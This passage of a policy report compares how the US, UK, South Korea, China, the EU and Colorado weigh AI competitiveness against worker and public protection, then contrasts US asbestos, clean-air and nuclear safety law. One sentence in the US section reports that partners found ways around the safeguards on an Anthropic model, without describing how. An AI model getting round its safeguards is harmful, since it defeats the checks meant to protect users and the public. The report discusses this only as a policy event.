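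| Deadline | Hardly any in the plan | Hardly any in the plan |
| Who is responsible | Several departments, plus a Justice Department task force that only challenges state AI laws | The Labor Department, mainly for training |
| Law | No new law, but lawsuits and faster permits under existing powers | No new law |

The grid money also helps customers other than data centres, so the funding gap is smaller than it looks. The last row matters more than this gap. The plan created no new laws or mandates, as the law blog Workplace Privacy Report (2025) pointed out, but the administration has used its existing powers to remove obstacles for industry.

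The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the public record on all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. The think tank counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33.

Like the count of tasks completed under Order 14110, these figures mostly measure administrative activity. The Wilson Center counted a recommendation as complete once an agency had produced a public administrative output, and most of its evidence consists of guidance, requests for information, funding calls and task forces. The Labor Department, for example, published an AI literacy framework and opened an apprenticeship portal, but neither shows how many people found better jobs. The Commerce Department received 78 applications for its AI export programme but named no priority packages, and the audit found no completed data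 centres attributable to the plan.

One conflict forced the administration to choose between two of the plan's goals, promoting exports of American AI and protecting national security. In June 2026, after partners of Anthropic reported ways around the safeguards on its new model, the administration put security first and temporarily limited access for people who were not "US persons". Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, reported that the White House's handling of such vulnerabilities had departed from the plan and unsettled the market. The Wilson Center's audit records no comparable intervention on behalf of workers.

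### The United Kingdom

In a 2023 white paper, the UK's Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. It did not rank the principles or give them legal force. Lord Harper, a member of that government, still defended the approach in a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wants existing regulators to balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation. Holmes (2026), a peer who campaigns for an AI bill, argues that these regulators lack the capacity, expertise and enforcement tools to do this.

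Regulators' duties on growth do have legal force. Since 2017 the "growth duty" has required certain regulators to "have regard" to promoting economic growth (National Audit Office, *Regulating for growth*, 2026). In 2024 the government announced that it would extend the duty to the communications, energy and water regulators (Whittaker, *Extension of the Growth Duty on UK regulators*). On paper, then, a regulator's core objectives come first, followed by growth, which it must at least consider, and then the AI principles.

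In practice the order is less clear. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, a commentator for the City of London think tank Long Finance recalls former heads of the water and energy regulators saying they had so many duties that one of them would always justify whatever they wanted to do. The National Audit Office found that regulators were changing how they worked in response to the growth duty, but it could not tell whether growth had benefited because the ministries responsible had no data.

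The government plans to strengthen the duty through a Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in May 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*, regulators would give growth more weight "without undermining" their core objectives, report on their progress, and receive "strategic steers" from ministers. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at the firm, expects the steers to be controversial because they affect regulators' independence.

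City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda* names the Health and Safety Executive among the regulators the government has in mind. This matters to warehouse workers because the agency enforces workplace safety law. Its core objective would still come first, as under the financial regulators' growth duty, but ministers could tell it how to support growth.

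The same bill would let ministers suspend laws for approved trials. According to the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the changes could become permanent if a trial proves safe and effective. The government promises safeguards for workers during trials. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) aims to have the powers ready next year, and gives delivery robots and medical treatments as examples.

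The growth goal also has the clearest numbers. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 contains 50 actions, and the UK government reported a year later that it had met 38 of them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the government had met only half of the actions on regulation. Public computing capacity for AI rose from 2 to 21 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), and the government's infographic on the plan (2026) sets a target of 420 by 2030.

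The law on AI safety has had a harder time. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, traces how the promise weakened:

- Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.
- In its first King's Speech, the Labour government would only "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".
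- The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill.

Some in Labour still expected an AI bill to come in 2026 (Centre Think Tank, 2025, *AI leadership requires legislation*). In December 2025, the technology minister said she did not expect one in the next parliamentary session (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister answering them pointed to the growth bill (Westminster Brief, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

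The government's tone changed in the autumn. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and another £500 million for testing advanced models, for AI-powered cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027.

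Britain's work on the safety of advanced models now has funding, a senior minister and a date, but the country still has no AI law. A domestic AI bill is supposed to follow international agreement and has no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government may gain some binding powers sooner through its cyber security bill. In October it proposed a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

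In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change". His speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), opens with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without enforcement. The growth bill is the government's main new plan for the Health and Safety Executive, which inherited the inspectorate's work.

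### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers both promotion and protection. Its first article combines protecting people's rights and dignity with strengthening national competitiveness. Under the act, the science ministry must write a national AI plan every three years.

The law therefore includes both goals, but its protective duties are weaker than they look. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes software for hiring decisions, must manage its risks, keep a human in charge and explain its results as far as technically possible. Software that sets one pace for a whole warehouse probably does not count as high-impact. A company that neglects its duties can be fined only if it also ignores an order to comply, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the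 first year, so none would come before late January 2027.

Support for industry continued that year. Amendments that took effect on 21 July require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and provide help for people who struggle to use AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), a Korean report on the Act's first six months. Companies were still asking which systems count as high-impact. In August the government added national ethics principles on values such as human dignity and the common good. Experts interviewed for Lee's *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) said these are closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules.

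Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has praised the emphasis on guidance before penalties as a model for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS has an interest in light penalties, but it is right that companies need time to learn a new law. By the four signs, competitiveness ranks first for now. One ministry both promotes AI and enforces the Act, and it has started the promotion before the fines.

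### China

Chinese officials use the formula "coordinating development and security", which ranks neither goal above the other. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 added the formula to the Cybersecurity Law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also place equal emphasis on both goals.

The four signs show that the priority depends on the subject. Security takes priority where AI could influence public opinion. Companies that offer the public generative AI services with that potential must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The 2023 rules do not cover companies that use generative AI only internally, and there the stronger signs point to development. In its August 2025 "AI Plus" policy, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The same policy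 calls for assessing the risks to employment but gives no number or date.

"Security" in this formula mainly means the security of the state, so it does little to protect a packer from back injury. But China has regulated software that sets the pace of work. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that food delivery platforms kept cutting the time their software allowed riders, and that riders ran red lights to keep up. In 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms to stop judging riders by the "strictest algorithm" and choose a middle setting. Since March 2022, binding rules on recommendation algorithms have required platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve how their software handles orders and working time.

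This is more specific than anything about work in the American or British plans. It is still a weak limit because neither text includes a number, so a platform that makes all its settings faster also makes the middle one faster. The rules cover platforms, so any limit on the pace a warehouse sets for its own packers would have to come from ordinary labour law.

### What comparative studies measure

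Researchers have mostly compared how much space strategies give to each goal. In *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, Papyshev and Yarime (2023) analysed 31 national strategies using hand coding and topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They identified thirteen functions of the state, from research funding to ethics, and grouped them under development, control and promotion.

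Every strategy included all three themes, in different proportions. EU countries gave most weight to control, the UK, the US and Ireland to promotion through the private sector, and East Asian and post-Soviet countries to development led by the state. This is decent evidence that governments almost everywhere list goals side by side, but weaker evidence about their priorities, because a strategy can discuss ethics at length without funding it. The coding also doesn't record what a government does when two themes conflict, and the study predates the 2025 plans.

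*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) is a close reading of the national AI strategies of China, the US, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, though their visions of the future differed. Four countries are too few for a general rule, but the finding suggests one way that conflicts between goals can drop out of a strategy. A government that treats adoption as inevitable does not have to ask whether a warehouse should use AI software, only how its packers will adapt. That would fit the US strategy's focus on retraining.

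### The case for leaving goals unranked

Besides winning supporters, a strategy that doesn't rank its goals can help a government coordinate people whom no minister can command. For instance, the US programme that gives researchers access to computing relies on 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to the Wilson Center. A shared list of goals also lets each ministry start work on its own part, and much of that work involves no conflict between goals.

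Governments can also revise a strategy quickly. Burnham made his statement six months after a King's Speech with no AI bill, without having to amend anything. He cited new evidence, telling MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A ranking of goals from 2023 would have reflected a very different technology.

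The argument from speed is the stronger of the two, but it has limits. Laws can also change quickly, as when South Korea amended its Act within six months of its taking effect. Governments can also revise policies often without learning whether they work. The National Audit Office counted ten British initiatives since 2005 to support growth by cutting the cost of regulation, but found no data on whether the growth duty had worked.

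Coordination also fails when goals conflict, because a shared list does not show how the Health and Safety Executive should decide when a minister wants the warehouse software approved and the injury figures are bad. If ministers can revise a promise quickly, they can also drop it quietly. The British government went from "binding regulation" to no timetable in a little over two years without breaking any law. Its promise to working people would be even easier to abandon, because it has no budget, date or bill.

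## Resolving a conflict by delay or amendment: the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

A government cannot drop a promise it has already put into law as quietly as the British government dropped its AI bill, but legislators who do not want to repeal a protective rule can postpone it. Supporters of protection keep the rule in law, and companies get more time before they have to comply. In effect, competitiveness takes priority over protection until the new date, when the order reverses unless legislators postpone the rule again.

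Postponing a rule gives companies more relief than a grace period on penalties does. Under South Korea's grace period, companies already have to comply and only the fines are delayed, whereas a postponed rule does not bind companies yet.

### How the EU moved the date

Under the original AI Act, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants, would have applied from 2 August 2026. Vendors were supposed to have harmonised standards to follow by then. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. National governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

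On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Commission wanted the rules' start date to depend on whether standards or other tools were available. Once the Commission confirmed that they were, vendors of stand-alone systems would have had six months to comply, and makers of regulated products with built-in AI would have had twelve. Without that confirmation, the rules would still have started on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

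According to Niestadt's longer briefing, the Commission estimated that its changes would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The delay would account for €68 million to €204 million. The total uses the upper figure, and those savings end once the rules apply. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, so the savings have no matching estimate of how the delay might harm applicants rejected by untested software.

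The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the old deadline.

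### What changed and what the Commission did not get

The European Union's final text moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The law also made three other kinds of change:

- **Machinery:** Makers of machines with built-in AI, such as packing robots, now answer mainly to the EU's machinery regulation instead of to both laws. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028, so the level of protection depends on what it writes.
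- **Smaller firms:** Companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business can now use simplified documentation and face a lower cap on fines.
- **New bans:** Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned "nudifier" tools, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The Commission had not proposed these bans. The Council and Parliament added them, and they also rejected or weakened several of the Commission's requests:

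| What the Commission proposed | What the final law contains |
|---|---|
| A start date that depends on the standards | Fixed dates |
| No registration for systems that their vendors consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Registration, with a shorter entry |
| A looser test for using sensitive data to detect bias | Use only where "strictly necessary" |
| A duty on governments, instead of companies, to promote AI literacy | Companies must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any level of it |
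| Six more months for existing generative systems to mark their output as AI-made | Four more months, until 2 December 2026 |

Legislators kept more protection than the Commission wanted on registration, sensitive data, literacy and marking. Matheson's *EU Legislators Reach Agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* describes the shorter extension for marking as a compromise. The fixed dates were less of a defeat for the Commission because they match the latest dates in its own proposal, which would have let the rules start earlier if the standards had arrived quickly. Fixed dates therefore give vendors at least as much time, but companies will get no extra time if the standards are late again.

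### The warehouse after the Omnibus

Since February 2025, the warehouse company has not been allowed to use software that infers packers' moods from their faces, and the Omnibus left that ban in force. But until December 2027, the software it uses to rank applicants or rate packers does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, such as bias testing. Vendors may already use sensitive data to run the bias tests that the postponed rules will later require.

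For some software the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the rules' start date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, this exemption covers every copy of the same model. A vendor that sells its first ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to new customers for years without meeting the requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, which the Omnibus widened to cover sixteen more months of new products.

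This makes the Act less coherent. In 2028 two employers could buy ranking tools that both select group B at 60% of group A's rate, though only one of the vendors might have had to document the gap. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to avoid major redesigns, even ones that would narrow the gap. Vendors update software often, so many may lose the exemption quickly, depending on which changes authorities consider significant. The Act's bans have no such exemption.

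The Omnibus clarified that software used solely to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger people. It did not help packers whose software only sets their pace, because that software can injure them even when it works as intended.

### Why the bans held and the duties slipped

One explanation is that a company can obey a ban without a technical standard. An employer complies with the ban on emotion recognition by not using it, but a vendor whose ranking tool must have "appropriate" accuracy wants to know how authorities will measure accuracy. The law's recitals attribute the delay to the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

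This explanation is incomplete, because other parts of the Act went ahead without standards. Duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them and instead pointed developers to a code of practice. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they changed their safety practices in response.

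The ban on nudifier tools is another counterexample. It covers systems not designed to make such images, if the images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That phrase is about as vague as "appropriate" accuracy, and no harmonised standard defines it. Yet legislators gave companies only about four months to comply.

The missing standards seem to have made the delay easier to justify without making it unavoidable. The number of companies affected probably mattered too. High-risk duties affect vendors and employers in eight areas of life, while few politicians would want to defend nudifier apps. Timing also helped the ban on emotion recognition, which had already applied for nine months when the Commission made its proposal. Postponing it would have meant legalising a practice that employers had been told to stop.

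### Too little, too much or only more time

The European Commission presents the Omnibus as part of its plan to make Europe more competitive. It promises easier compliance for companies and the same benefits for society, safety and fundamental rights (*EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). There is a good argument for the delay. A vendor that builds its own bias tests in 2026 might have to rebuild them when the standard is published, and without a standard, authorities in different countries might judge the same tool differently.

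Industry groups mostly welcomed the delay, but some wanted more time, including two telecoms associations that asked for a full year between the publication of standards and the start of the rules. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, in which firms called the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, too costly and too complicated. Those complaints cover about a dozen bills in fields from energy to agriculture, so they are weak evidence about the AI changes.

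Before the Commission published its proposal, trade unions and rights groups called on it in a public letter to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act and other laws on digital rights. A second letter, in February 2026, asked legislators to restore registration for systems that vendors consider exempt, and they did. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) relays criticism that the changes weaken human rights protections and favour companies. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch warned, according to Euronews, that a biased model could lead to someone being refused a loan without their knowledge. The same could happen to a job applicant.

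The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus from the other side, because she thinks the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels has only given itself more time. She seems largely right about the high-risk requirements. The vendor of a ranking tool will face almost the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026, and the word "appropriate" will still need interpreting. But the delay does affect people who apply for jobs in the meantime, because those duties will not yet apply to the tools that rank them.

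Philip Haynes, a public policy professor, argues in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the Omnibus reflects a shift in EU priorities from managing risk and protecting rights towards removing barriers for business. The delay fits that view well, but the registration duty and the new bans complicate it, since Parliament and the Council were more protective than the Commission.

Some delay was reasonable because the standards were not ready. The permanent exemption for private-sector systems sold in the meantime is harder to justify. Once the standards exist, the vendors of those systems could follow them as easily as their competitors, and legislators could have set a final deadline for those systems, as they did for public authorities' systems.

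The extra time will help only if the institutions use it well. There is still no standard on bias, but in November the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that public hospitals and some other users must complete. It is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027.

### How one delay can lead to another

A postponement also affects how seriously companies take the next deadline. Suppose that preparing early would cost a vendor €100,000 and that preparing in a rush would cost €150,000. If legislators scrap the rule first, a vendor that waited pays nothing. Let *C* be the cost of preparing early, *R* the extra cost of rushing, and *q* the probability that the rule never applies. Waiting is cheaper on average when

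(1 − *q*)(*C* + *R*) < *C*, which is the same as *q* > *R* / (*C* + *R*).

With these invented figures, the vendor should wait if it thinks the chance of escaping the rule is above one third. A postponement gives it some reason to raise that estimate. If many vendors then wait, they can truthfully tell legislators shortly before the deadline that the industry isn't ready, which strengthens the case for another delay. Fixed dates help only if companies believe the dates will hold.

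### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado vendors that waited to comply avoided the state's original AI rules. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 and modelled it on the EU's risk categories, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education, and would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite reservations.

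Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026), and legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 1 May 2026 they introduced a replacement, which passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May (Proskauer, *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, so the original Act never took effect.

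Colorado's new law still covers employment decisions but drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) summarises the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although as of May a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

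Under the 2024 Act, an employer whose tool selected applicants from group B at 60% of group A's rate would probably have had to address the gap. The new law mainly requires the employer to disclose that it uses the tool, keep records and provide for human review. A rejected applicant from group B may learn more about why the tool rejected her, but the gap can remain unless someone successfully challenges it under ordinary discrimination law.

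Colorado's original law had drawn a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). The new law also removed the duty that President Trump's December 2025 order had objected to. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but the governor had doubts about the original law from the start, and attempts to amend it began before the order.

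Delay gave opponents in both the EU and Colorado more time to seek changes. The EU kept its main duties for hiring software, while Colorado removed its central duty. The EU's procedure may partly explain the difference, since the Commission must propose an amendment and both Parliament and the Council must agree to it. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, whereas Colorado replaced its Act in two weeks. Two cases are too few to show that postponed rules tend to get weaker, and EU companies still have a year before the hiring rules apply. The Commission is reviewing the cumulative impact of all its digital laws, which gives opponents another chance to seek changes before December 2027.

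## Safety laws that rank their goals compared with laws that leave them open

No AI framework has a long enough record to show whether a law that ranks its goals leads to safer and more coherent decisions than one that only lists them. The EU's rules for hiring software do not apply until December 2027, and Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. Older US safety law has decades of results. Congress put safety above cost for some hazards and told an agency to weigh the two for others.

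Three tests help to compare these laws:

1. **Consistency across cases:** whether agencies and courts settled the same conflict the same way for similar products or plants.
2. **Stability across governments:** whether the answer survived a change of president.
3. **Measured safety results:** whether deaths, accidents or exposures fell, and whether the law's order of goals is a likely reason.

The first two tests measure coherence, and the third measures safety outcomes.

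### Asbestos before and after 2016

Asbestos regulation is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of ranking goals, because Congress changed the order of goals in a law that already covered asbestos. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical already on the market only if it posed an "unreasonable risk". *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) explains that Congress did not define that phrase but required EPA to consider the economic consequences of a restriction as well as the health effects. EPA also had to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would adequately protect against the risk.

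In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned almost all uses of asbestos. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges objected that EPA had compared a total ban only with doing nothing, without working out how many lives a milder rule would save and at what cost. They also held that benefits EPA had not quantified could decide only close cases. EPA did not try again. According to Nakayama (1992), it had issued only four rules under the law to reduce exposure to chemicals, including the asbestos rule.

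In 2016 Congress split the decision into two steps. EPA first decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, without considering "costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, EPA must regulate the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable, and can consider costs only in choosing how to do so. In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that companies were still known to import.

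That ban would have been hard to defend under the old law. In the rule itself, EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), the agency compared the costs for eight chlorine plants with the value of the cancers that the ban would prevent. The plants would have to invest $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion, but many would have replaced their asbestos equipment eventually anyway, and the new equipment uses less energy. The yearly figures therefore depend heavily on the discount rate, which determines how much less a dollar counts the further in the future it lies:

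| Discount rate | Net cost to the chlorine plants per year | Value of cancers avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | From a saving of $1 million to a cost of $7 million | About $6,000 |
| 7% | $34 million to $43 million | About $3,000 |

At a 7% discount rate, the costs are more than ten thousand times the cancer benefits. EPA had no data for some other benefits, such as fewer cases of the lung disease asbestosis, and it expected that lower electricity use could reduce air pollution, a benefit worth millions of dollars a year. Even so, the judges who rejected the 1989 ban for relying on unquantified benefits would probably have rejected this one too. These figures are the best evidence that barring EPA from considering cost in the risk finding changed the decision.

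They are also evidence that the ban came too late to do much for safety. US consumption of raw asbestos had already fallen to less than 0.1% of its early-1970s peak. Lawsuits by sick workers, workplace exposure limits and substitutes probably caused most of that decline, without a general ban. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so deaths will continue for years whatever EPA does now.

### What else could explain the asbestos ban

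Rothschild, who read EPA's internal files, thinks Congress fixed the wrong problem in 2016. In her account, the White House budget office delayed EPA's 1989 asbestos ban after industry lobbying and made the agency refer asbestos to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. EPA then left risks to the general population and some known diseases out of its analysis, and assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure. It also refused to put a monetary value on the lives it expected to save. She argues that the benefits would have exceeded the costs under the standard methods of the time.

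If she is right, the 1991 ruling shows only that EPA balanced badly, not that balancing cannot protect people. The 2016 amendments also did more than bar EPA from considering cost when it judges a chemical's risk. They dropped the "least burdensome" test, ended the old trial-like hearings and set deadlines for reviewing chemicals. The deadlines alone might explain why EPA finally acted.

The ranking also shifted disputes over cost into the risk finding. During Trump's first term, EPA concluded that 16 of 32 uses of asbestos posed no unreasonable risk, after counting only two of the cancers that asbestos causes. When it assessed the solvent 1,4-dioxane, it ignored exposure through drinking water because other laws covered water, although millions of people had the chemical in their tap water. EPA's career staff disclosed that political appointees had removed fetal heart defects from a draft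 assessment of another solvent. Officials can make such choices without mentioning cost. The invented safety scores for the warehouse software raised the same problem, because a strict ranking lets whoever controls the scores determine the decision.

### Whether the chemical rules lasted

The asbestos ban has so far survived a change of government. In June 2025 the Trump administration asked the court to pause the industry's lawsuit while EPA reconsidered the ban, which could have taken up to thirty months, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. EPA abandoned the reconsideration a month later, and by June 2026 its lawyers were defending the ban in court (Borst (2026), *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*). The industry dropped one of its claims because its members were complying with the requirement at issue (Bloomberg Law (2026), *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim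 in Asbestos Lawsuit*).

On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the 1989 ban, dismissed every challenge to the new one in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*. The judges found that the industry groups, the steelworkers' union and the public health groups had all failed to prove standing, meaning a right to sue. The ban therefore remains in place, but no court has ruled on whether it complies with the 2016 law.

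The union had complained that the ban was inconsistent. EPA gave temporary protection to workers who handle asbestos gaskets in titanium dioxide plants, but not to those in other chemical plants. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) points out that the union lost partly because it described thousands of exposed workers without naming one. A union that went to a US federal court to challenge an inspectorate's decision on packing speed could fail for the same reason.

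Regulation of other chemicals has fared worse under the same ranking. The solvent methylene chloride has killed dozens of workers over several decades. In 2020 Trump's EPA found that it posed an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 uses (Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, 2026). Biden's EPA replaced these findings with a single one for the whole chemical and, unlike Trump's EPA, assumed that workers wear no protective equipment. In 2024 it banned 40 of the uses. The Trump administration stopped defending two of EPA's legal positions in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025), and the Fifth Circuit struck the rule down in September 2026.

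The judges in the methylene chloride case wanted a separate risk finding for each use and evidence for the assumption about equipment. They also read the instruction to regulate only "to the extent necessary" as a limit on EPA (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). Another appeals court faulted EPA for doing too little about a flame retardant and told it to tighten the limits or justify them better (Borst, 2026, *Court orders EPA to redo Biden-era flame retardant rule*).

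Barring the consideration of cost has not made decisions on chemicals very consistent. By April 2026, EPA was preparing a rule that would let it leave some uses and exposures out of its evaluations (Latham & Watkins, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, 2026). The rule could change many risk findings without changing how the law ranks its goals.

### Air quality: health without cost

The Clean Air Act of 1970 ranks its goals more strictly and has a longer record. EPA must set national limits for common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these limits. States can consider cost later, when they decide which power plants, factories and vehicles must cut their emissions.

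The ranking recently survived a serious court challenge. In 2024 Biden's EPA lowered the yearly limit for fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The Trump administration asked an appeals court to throw out the new limit, arguing among other things that EPA should have considered the costs to businesses. The court refused in June 2026, as Daly (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*. It also rejected industry's claim that concern for environmental justice had improperly influenced the decision (King (2026), in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). EPA can still rewrite the limit, but it would have to give reasons based on health.

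Other clean air policies were less stable. In the same six months, the administration repealed a key rule underlying federal climate regulation and rolled back limits on ethylene oxide, an industrial chemical, according to Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026).

By EPA's figures, combined emissions of the six common pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the economy more than tripled. The health-only limits are only one cause of this fall. Much of it came from emission standards for cars and factories, and Congress allowed EPA to consider cost in many of those. Power companies also switched from coal to gas because of price. Air pollution fell substantially in the EU too, where legislators weigh cost when they set limits. The US figures are therefore consistent with the view that a health-only goal drives progress, but also with the view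 that it only set the direction and rules that weigh cost caused most of the reduction.

Critics also claim that EPA considers cost without admitting it. Scientists have found no level of soot below which it is harmless, so a limit based on health alone would have no obvious stopping point above zero. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in *Whitman* that the law does not require EPA to eliminate every risk, but EPA still has to choose between a limit of 9 micrograms and the 5 that the World Health Organization recommends. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant argued in 2004 that EPA had no consistent principle for such choices and presented policy judgements as science. EPA had conceded long before, in a review of its own cost-benefit analyses, that criteria such as health thresholds often provide no clear distinctions.

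Some direct evidence supports the critics' claim. Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* summarises a study of EPA rules on pesticides, asbestos and toxic air pollutants, which found that EPA was less likely to choose a standard that cost more, other things being equal. The study did not cover the limits on soot and smog, but in 2011 President Obama told EPA to withdraw a tighter limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and cited the burden of regulation on a recovering economy.

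Cost can also delay compliance with laws that rank health first. Los Angeles has never met the federal health-based ozone limits, which have applied there for more than forty years. But explicit limits at least let residents measure how far the city falls short.

A health-only rule for packing speed would create a similar problem. If back injuries rise gradually with speed, no speed is entirely safe, and the inspectorate would have to choose a limit while officially ignoring the cost. Letting the inspectorate consider cost openly might be more honest, but it would give employers another ground for suing.

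### Nuclear power: a floor, then a cost test

US nuclear law requires a minimum level of safety regardless of cost, but lets regulators consider cost when they demand more. The Atomic Energy Act sets that minimum at "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), an appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. Under the NRC's own rule for existing plants, an extra measure must substantially increase safety, and the gain must justify the cost.

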